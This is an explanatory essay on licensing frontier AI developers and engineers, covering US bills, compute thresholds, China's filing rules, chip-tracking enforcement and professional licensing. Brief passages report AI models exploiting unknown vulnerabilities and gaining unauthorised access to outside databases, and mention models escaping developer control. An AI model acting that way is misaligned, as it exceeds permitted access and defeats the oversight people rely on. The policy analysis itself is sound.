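# Licensing who may build frontier AI models, and who may learn to

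## What a licence to build frontier AI would restrict

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would make it illegal to build the most capable AI models, or in some versions to release them, without official permission. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones overtake older ones. Some proposals would license companies, while others would license individual engineers, the computation used to produce a model, or the finished model before its release.

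In the United States, a company that can pay for the chips and the staff may currently start work on a frontier model without asking anyone, and it chooses whom to hire and what to teach them. It also largely designs its own safety practices. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models in force since January 2026, lets companies work out how they will manage risk and requires them to disclose the result. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is named after this arrangement, in which the state trusts the companies' expertise and gives public bodies the job of checking their claims.

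Few companies build frontier AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the American advocacy think tank Center for American Progress, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in front. It also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones.

### How firms make a frontier model

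A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a program has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The program repeats this over a huge body of text, which *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likens to nearly the entire internet. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else that nobody specifically set out to teach it.

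A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They have it imitate good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at a task are scored and its weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The score may come from people comparing answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took about 99 percent of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run), but that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share for this further training at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. These are outsiders' estimates and more than a year old.

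Developers, sometimes with outside experts, then test the model for dangerous abilities and check how well they can control it. If the results are bad, they may adjust the model further or stop the release. The firm may release the model as a chatbot, sell access through an interface that other companies' software can call, or post the weights online for anyone to download. Once it has posted the weights, it has no practical way of getting them back.

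The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Firms use their models internally, for writing code and other work, before releasing them to the public. A model also often performs better when it has more computing time to work on a question, so its abilities when training ends don't fully show what it can do later. This is partly why *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for rules during development, at release and afterwards.

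The work needs several kinds of staff. Data engineers collect and clean the text. Researchers choose the model's design and run small experiments to predict how a large run will behave. Systems engineers keep thousands of chips working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that training runs routinely fail partway and that staff have to restart them from a saved checkpoint. Other people write the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, try to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour, or guard the weights against theft. Managers decide when to release the model. Anyone drafting a licence for "AI engineers" would have to say which of these people need one, and it isn't obvious that the same rule should cover data engineers and the managers who approve releases.

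Few organisations can afford all this. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

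Money already restricts which firms can enter, and a licence for firms would add a legal barrier. An engineer doesn't need a billion dollars, only a job at one of these firms, which can now hire whomever they choose. A licence for engineers would close that route to anyone unlicensed.

### Licences, certificates and registers

People use "licence" loosely in this debate. In the strict sense, a licence is permission without which an activity is illegal. Driving on a public road without one is an offence, however well someone drives. Certification is weaker. A sommelier's diploma helps a waiter find work, but a restaurant may let anyone pour the wine. Registration often involves no test. Someone who opens a café in England must register it with the local council, which cannot refuse.

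New York has opened an online portal where large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. From that date they must also publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These requirements are a burden, and the state may take action against a company that fails to register, but a company does not have to pass a test of competence to register.

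External audits are the closest thing to certification. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by 31 December. A favourable audit may reassure customers and officials, but because the accord is voluntary, an unfavourable one would not make it illegal for the company to train its next model.

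A scheme's name can be misleading. A register is a licensing scheme if an official can remove a company from it and working while unregistered is a crime, while a licence that an office grants to every applicant who pays the fee is closer to a register. The important details in any proposal are whether anyone can refuse permission, on what grounds, and what happens to a person or company that proceeds without it.

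### Firm, person, training run or model

It also matters what the licence attaches to. Suppose an experienced engineer leaves a large AI company to found a start-up.

- Under a firm licence, the start-up needs its own permission before it does the restricted work. The engineer needs none, and could go to any company that already holds a licence, even after a dismissal for cutting corners.
- Under a personal licence, the engineer's permission comes along to the new job. If a licensing body withdraws it for incompetence or misconduct, no other employer can lawfully put that engineer on the same work.
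- If the licence attaches to the training run, the start-up can do small experiments freely and must apply only when it plans a run above some size.
- If it attaches to the released model, the start-up may train whatever it can afford and use the result in-house. It needs approval only when it wants to offer the model to others.

Proposals differ on this point, and some combine the options. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act, which she has not introduced as a bill, would mainly license firms, on the model of bank charters. Companies valued at $1 billion or more could operate only with the approval of Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework would also restrict models, by requiring federal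 approval before high-risk systems are released. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing the release of frontier models and "potentially" their development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best case for attaching rules to the firm, though they discuss regulation in general and do not ask for a licence. They argue that a single model or training run is a bad unit to regulate. A small model can be more capable than its size suggests, as OpenAI's o1-mini was in 2024. Some of the risk also comes from how a company operates rather than from any model, such as how it protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. That seems right, but it leaves out individuals, such as an engineer who ignores rules that the company satisfies on paper.

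A licence for people who use AI systems is a different proposal, since it would leave the building of models open.

### Two senses of "training"

A rule against "unlicensed training" could restrict what a company may compute, if "training" refers to training runs, the computations that produce models from data. It could also restrict who may learn, if the term covers the training of engineers, as when a junior engineer learns the work from someone who has done it before.

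In practice, the second kind of limit can also control who builds. Managing a very large training run depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. For instance, an engineer has to judge whether an odd reading halfway through a run is harmless or a reason to stop. Published papers and practice on smaller models help, but individuals can't afford a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If only five to ten American firms can carry one out, a beginner who wants the full experience has to get a job at one of them.

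When a frontier AI firm picks its junior staff, it also picks many of the people who could later found a rival or inspect one for the government. This happens without any statute. If a licence required two years of supervised work on frontier models, the existing firms would decide who could meet that requirement, because they would control the only places to do the work. This would be true even if the licensing body were fair and its examination open to everyone.

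### Why restrict entry, and why not

Supporters of restriction worry first that a well-meaning but incompetent developer will not see the danger in what it has built. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that it is hard to prevent misuse of a released model. This was largely a forecast at the time, but three years later Singer and colleagues described documented cases in which models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

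Misconduct is a separate problem, because more skill does not prevent it. A developer may understand the risk and still skip the tests, or hide a bad result to keep to a launch date. Under a licensing system, an authority could respond by revoking the developer's licence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren expressed similar distrust in December 2026, when she cited the chip maker Nvidia as proof that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves.

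The remaining argument is that having fewer builders, even if all of them are able and honest, leaves fewer places from which a dangerous model or the method of making it could spread. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon. If such a model leaks, or its maker posts it online, other people can remove its safeguards.

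A licence protects the companies that already have one. Fewer rivals may mean higher prices and less choice for users. Progress, including on safety, may also slow if capable newcomers have to wait for permission or give up. Anderljung and colleagues accept that overregulation could stifle innovation, and weigh that risk against the danger of regulation falling behind the technology.

Licensing also risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the government has little technical expertise in AI, and a licensing body that lacked expertise would probably rely on the companies for it. The policy debate has already drawn on company expertise. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, although the paper states that their names imply no endorsement by their employers.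 The Center for American Progress fears a different abuse, in which a president holds back one company's model but lets through a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor.

### The law in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no federal or state law in the United States requires a firm or an engineer to hold a licence to train a frontier model. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) finds no single comprehensive federal law on AI development. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing of development or release.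 These findings apply only to the United States, since the European Union, Britain and China make their own rules.

The rules on releasing models are less clear. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it broadly only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. That description seems fair for releases, though it doesn't cover the decision to start a training run. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already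 does. They count it among three serious federal proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but by their account none would license the people who build them.

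## Licences for firms: triggers, conditions and enforcement

ControlAI, a campaign group that fears human extinction from superintelligent AI, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that companies be required to apply for a licence before any training run that would use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 300 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 5.6 trillion tokens would slightly exceed that threshold.

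### One application from start to finish

To estimate the compute for a run, engineers multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. For this company's model:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP

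Compute is appealing as a trigger largely because the company can do this sum before it rents any chips. Tests of the model's abilities would be a better guide to the danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists. ControlAI mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside compute, but doesn't name any or give a score.

ControlAI would also license cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can theoretically reach that speed, so the rule would cover many sites too small to train a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold for clusters a thousand times higher.

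A site working at exactly 10¹⁷ operations per second would need more than three years to finish the company's run. The low limit makes more sense as a guard against splitting a run across sites. Twelve such sites could in theory finish it in just over three months, although they would waste a lot of time passing data to one another.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) describes separate licences for data centres and developers, using Microsoft and OpenAI as his example. Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model in one of them, and later for a deployment licence to offer the model to customers. One advantage is that officials could inspect a data centre once, rather than every time a customer plans a training run.

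The application would have to include a detailed plan for managing the model's risks, and ControlAI specifically asks for a shutdown procedure. Smith, a policy analyst at the think tank RAND, suggests more concrete conditions, such as restricting access to the weights, running a programme against insider threats and testing the model for dangerous abilities at regular intervals during training.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. An inspector can find out which employees can copy the weights. It is harder to establish whether a half-trained model is dangerous, and Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was still in its infancy. If the tests are unreliable, the regulator may turn down safe models or approve dangerous ones, and a company that passed could cite its licence in its defence if something went wrong.

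In ControlAI's plan for the United States, the president would nominate commissioners to lead the agency and the Senate would confirm them. A separate board would set the thresholds. The plan has no deadline for decisions and no appeal procedure. If an applicant has already rented 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, waiting costs it $480,000 a day. It might therefore apply before it has settled the design, so officials would be judging a plan that is likely to change.

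Under Smith's scheme, a company that has trained a model under licence must still show, before releasing it, that the model behaves safely and that any problems the tests revealed have been dealt with. After release, the company might have to monitor what users ask and what the model answers. Smith also considers a lighter version that requires only a deployment licence, with conditions on how the company trained the model. A drawback of this version is that a foreign state could steal the weights from an insecure data centre before the company applied for a licence.

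ControlAI's application licence is for other firms that build products on the model. A firm making a tool for hospitals, for example, would declare its purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the tool closely resembled a licensed product and did not make the model significantly more capable. Even so, a scheme designed for a handful of AI developers would also cover many ordinary software companies.

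Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would instead require the regulator to approve each large project before large-scale training and again before deployment. Experiments on the model would have to demonstrate its safety. American regulators approve new drugs and aircraft in a similar way. Even a company with an excellent record would have to start again with each new model. ControlAI leaves unclear whether its training licence would work like this or cover all of a company's later runs. A lasting licence would be cheaper for companies, but it would give the regulator less chance to object to a particular run.

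ControlAI's version for other countries would let the regulator withdraw a company's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges if it breaks certain prohibitions, which apply to models of any size. One of them forbids AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Companies already use their models to write code, so on a strict reading a company could lose its licence for something its engineers do every day. Deletion also works only if nobody else has copies of the systems.

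### From the 2023 proposals to the 2026 bills

Licensing had powerful supporters in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke licences if necessary. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley followed with a bipartisan framework that, as Smith notes, called for licensing advanced models. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

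Most of the leading federal texts of 2026 let companies build first and give officials some way to stop them. This favours companies when officials are slow or unsure, because a company can proceed until officials step in. Under a licence, it would have to wait for their approval.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, is a detailed example. It would not apply to the company above. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. If the company planned a run of that size, it could still start without permission. Its duties would then depend on its finances, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

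- Any developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit.
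- With more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, the developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The verifier could see its unredacted records at any time.

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test before it faces heavier duties. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell could therefore train a very large model and face only the lightest duties. Anthropic's proposed rules avoid this gap because either high revenue or high research spending would be enough to trigger the heavier duties.

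The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a licence for organisations that verify frontier models, but not for the companies that build them. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests. It would lose the licence if the plan turned out to be misleading or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if the precautions for a model it had verified proved inadequate, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

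The nearest thing to revocation for a developer is an emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The power covers training, but it is a power of suspension rather than a licence because a company could carry on unless ordered to stop.

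The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could reach a House vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan outlined her own revision, which would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

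Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full revised text was still missing ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could still veto it.

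Senate negotiators have been working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on aides and others close to the talks, that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, no text had been published and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. The bill would create a licence for releases only if companies had to wait for approval, as they would under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. If they could release a model whenever officials did not object, it would create a veto instead.

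Anthropic's draft bill is further from a licence. Baker Botts reports that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. A judge is a useful check on an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons, but the government might have to gather its evidence while the model was already in use. The draft was still private and at an early stage in November.

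Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework is strictly a firm licence, though it is still not a bill. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from her office, describes the charter as a requirement for doing business in the United States, under which companies that don't comply "get shut down". Broadband Breakfast adds that a charter would need reapproval every ten years and that executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

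Many of the charter's conditions have little to do with whether a model is safe. A chartered company could not take part in search or social media, and would have to give a union representative a seat on its board. These conditions make the charter a tool for reshaping the industry, and a company could lose permission to operate even if its model were safe. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a shop that adds a chatbot to its website would need a charter.

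Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause isn't a licence, because it would apply to all developers regardless of competence, but the new agency might grant permissions after the pause.

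### China's filing rules

China already has something close to a release licence. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

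In practice, a filing works more like a licence than an entry in a register, because officials examine the service and can hold back its release. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, which suggests that a state can run approval before release for hundreds of products.

China's filing system is weaker evidence that officials can recognise a dangerous model, because much of the testing concerns politically forbidden content. It is easier to see whether a chatbot gives a banned answer than whether it could help someone build a weapon. The rules also leave out training, so a Chinese company may train a model of any size and use it internally without filing, as long as the model is not offered to the public.

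### How a compute threshold ages

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a stand-in for dangerous abilities, but the compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, notes that the compute needed to train an image-recognition model to the same performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

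Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute required for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The estimate ranged from five to 14 months, or a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

The table shows what would happen to the company's 10²⁵ run at three speeds. The cost estimates are based on H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40 percent of peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At the starting efficiency, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million.

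| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for the same capability after one year | After two years | Rental cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.8 million |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.5 million |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | $0.4 million |

At a gain of three times a year, a rival could match the company's model two years later with a ninth of the compute, or a thirty-sixth at six times a year. Either way, the rival would be far below the threshold and would need no training licence. Chips also get cheaper for the same work, so the real cost would probably fall further than the table shows.

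The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, doesn't allow regulators to lower its compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an Under Secretary of Commerce must review the threshold at least every two years and take efficiency gains into account, but may only raise it. If efficiency tripled every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only a tenth as many in a little over two years, and the Act would not cover it.

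There is a reasonable case for raising the threshold as frontier training runs grow. A fixed threshold would eventually cover companies well behind the leaders, whose models may no longer be a concern if danger depends on how a model compares with the newest ones. But some dangers don't depend on what other models exist. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can still do so after three other companies have overtaken its developer. A threshold that rises with the frontier will miss that model. Covering it would mean lowering the threshold as the capability takes less compute to reach, which would bring in more and more small developers.

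Compute is also a poor measure of abilities copied from another model. Through distillation, a company can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one and so acquire some of the larger model's abilities with little compute. The FRONTIER Act would count the compute used to train the small model and to make any later changes to it, but its definition doesn't mention the compute that went into the larger model.

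### Catching a run without a licence

A company that wants to avoid the rules can rent chips or buy them. If it rents, the cloud provider is well placed to notice. The 10²⁵-operation run in the example would keep 10,000 H100 chips busy for about 29 days, and a provider that checks its customers' identities would know who was running up the $14 million bill. The law could require providers to report any customer whose use passed a set amount.

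However, heavy use doesn't prove that a customer is training a model. A company with a popular chatbot may use just as many chips to answer questions, so the provider would have to look at how the chips exchange data, or ask the customer. A customer could also split a training run across several providers under different names, though this would slow the training.

Providers in other countries may have no duty to check. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to deal with Chinese developers who had been renting restricted American chips through overseas data centres.

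If a company owns its chips, no cloud provider can report it, so the regulator has to know where the chips are. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, so the first sale is fairly easy to record, but later sales are harder to follow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

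Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The chips' owner would give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would check whether the snapshots fit the record. They could check just a small sample of chips, because a large run uses thousands and the sample would probably include at least one of them.

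A more forceful option is a chip that needs a renewable key. A secure component in the chip would count its working time or operations. When the chip had used up the amount its key allowed, it would slow down or stop until it received a new digitally signed key, which the regulator would issue only to owners in good standing. Officials could then enforce the revocation of a licence without entering the building.

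This plan has fairly serious weaknesses. The millions of chips already in use were not built for it, and an owner with physical access might be able to break the secure component. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue allowances freely, and a fault in the system could shut down data centres whose operators had done nothing wrong.

Ordinary evidence, such as staff reports and product launches, may prove more useful. A large training run needs dozens of skilled people, any of whom might report it. A company that wants to earn money from a model eventually has to offer it to customers, though one that keeps the model for its own use is harder to catch.

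### Whether enforcement can work

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology that licensing could delay the spread of any fixed level of capability by a few years at most. A malicious developer can ignore a licensing law, so the state would have to monitor data centres to enforce it. As training gets cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller ones, in every country, and the surveillance would become draconian. The know-how was already widespread in 2023, by which time several organisations had published their full code and training methods. Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that licensing would entrench the largest companies.

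Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in two months. The pair put the cost below $1 million, but the rental prices they cite give a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though they point out that bulk buyers usually pay less.

Falcon is a poor example against a high threshold. Even at peak speed, its 384 A100s could have performed only about 6 × 10²³ operations in 60 days, a sixteenth of ControlAI's limit for a training licence. The case does show how broadly ControlAI would license data centres, because those chips are just fast enough to require a compute licence. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they still expect governments to need extraordinary powers unless every capable developer cooperates.

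Supporters of licensing can reply that frontier models are getting more expensive to train, even as older capabilities get cheaper. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 estimate of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for a frontier system fits that trend. So does the FRONTIER Act's top tier, for developers that spend $10 billion in three years, which would make little sense if nobody expected developers to spend that much. If only a few companies can afford to train the newest models, a regulator can monitor them without inspecting every server room.

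The reply works for a licence meant to supervise the leading developers, but it doesn't help much if the licence is meant to keep a particular ability out of circulation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active per token. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of ControlAI's threshold. Outside estimates for GPT-4, a much weaker model that OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

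DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding its earlier research and experiments. It then posted the weights online. An American licensing requirement would not have applied to the company, whatever its threshold.

The gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, also seems to be short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that it averaged about three months. That estimate is more than a year old and comes from a general index of capabilities, so it may not hold for a specific skill such as designing a pathogen. Still, it is well below the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan allowed. If a regulator refused one American company a licence because of what its model could do, a similar model might be available for download within months.

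The delay could be longer if a licence slowed all the leading companies at once. Developers of open-weight models learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on answers from the leaders' models, so they might slow down too. How much they would slow is unknown and would depend heavily on whether China adopted similar rules.

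## Licences for individual engineers

If only companies are licensed, an engineer who hides a bad test result can move to another licensed company and do it again. In the 2025 law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing the engineers themselves. Nobody could build commercial AI products without a licence, and engineers who fell below a minimum standard could lose theirs, as doctors and lawyers can.

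Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Her main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. She cites a study of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course, which found none fit for clinical use, although hospitals were already using such tools on patients.

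### How Sharma would create the profession

Many universities already teach similar AI courses, but few require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma would first make those subjects compulsory, then have Congress set up a federal licensing body of engineers and lay people. Her earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), described a body of AI engineers and left open whether Congress or the states should act.

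The licensing body would first decide who counts as an AI engineer. Sharma says that anyone who trains a model must count, and that anyone who configures one probably does. She leaves open whether people who compile the data or test the model would need a licence. The body could later create several grades of licence, or open some tasks to unlicensed staff. She would exempt academic research and volunteer open-source work, by analogy with medicine, where a doctor who studies a treatment in a laboratory isn't practising.

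The body and the professional associations would also write binding standards, which might require engineers to check training data for privacy violations or record their decisions. Sharma wants these standards to be far more detailed than a code of ethics, and modelled on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, reviewing research, testing drafts in the field and taking public comments. She finds the existing AI standards sparse by comparison.

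Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who ignored the standards. The board would investigate, hold a hearing in serious cases and choose a penalty, which could range from extra courses or a fine to loss of the licence. Sharma accepts that professions have used licensing to keep out competitors. She thinks public members on the board, proper funding and antitrust law can prevent that, though she expects the whole process to take years.

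A licence would also change how courts treat engineers who are sued. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry has been careless. The jury in a malpractice case against a doctor decides instead whether the doctor followed customary practice, which other doctors testify about. Sharma thinks engineers deserve the same treatment because some AI errors are unavoidable. Victims would benefit too, since professionals cannot use a contract to escape malpractice liability and the required records would help show where the work went wrong. She expects employers to pay for the insurance, as hospitals do.

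### Refusing an employer's order

Sharma also claims that a licence would let an engineer refuse an order. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would push care below the professional standard. Similarly, if the profession banned the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one. A company that overruled its engineers would risk being sued itself.

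In most American states, however, a company may dismiss an employee for almost any reason. Some courts protect a professional who refuses to break a rule of the profession, but they look for a clear rule. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to testing a drug containing saccharin on people. The company took her off the project and she resigned. She sued, relying partly on the Hippocratic oath, and lost. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in 1980 that a professional code can protect an employee, but it found no clear rule in the oath against continuing the research.

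An AI engineer who had only sworn to do no harm would probably lose as well. She would have a much better case if her manager had ordered her to skip a test that a binding standard required. So Sharma's claim depends much more on the standards than on the oath in her paper's title.

If everyone on the project needs a licence, the company also can't get around an engineer's refusal by giving the job to someone else, because the same rule binds any replacement. Under a law that only protected whistleblowers, the company could leave the objector in her post and find a colleague willing to do the work.

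Still, a doctor who falls out with one hospital can apply to thousands of others, while a frontier engineer has only a handful of possible employers. Sharma says licensed engineers could leave and start rivals, since they would keep their licences. That works if the new company makes hospital software, but it is less help to an engineer who wants to build frontier models and can't afford a training run.

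### What changes for frontier models

Sharma writes about commercial AI products in general, and her exemption for research would be a problem at a frontier company. Before the company sells anything, a thief could steal the weights or the model could cause damage during a test. A licence meant to prevent these harms would have to cover the training run, even if the company called the project research.

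Sharma's standards would also be harder to write. She says the right way to build a model depends on its purpose. Engineers can test a COVID-19 tool on scans from patients whose diagnosis they already know. A frontier model has no single purpose, so a standard has to cover uses that the model's makers never planned.

The malpractice rule could even protect bad habits. Only a handful of companies shape the custom in frontier AI, compared with thousands of hospitals in medicine. If those companies all cut testing from six weeks to one to keep up with each other, one week becomes the custom, and an engineer who follows it is fairly safe in court. The licensing body could prevent this by setting a minimum in advance, but most of the people who know what the minimum should be work for those companies.

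Engineers' liability insurance would also cover almost none of the victims' losses after a major AI disaster. A typical American doctor's policy covers about $1 million per claim, while Anthropic's draft bill addresses disasters that cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threat of losing their careers might still make engineers more careful.

### Choi's case for malpractice without licences

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers whether courts should hold AI developers to a professional standard without any licensing law. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks a court should treat an occupation as a profession if it meets three conditions:

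- Practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain.
- That uncertainty makes some bad outcomes unavoidable.
- Society needs the service even though it sometimes goes wrong.

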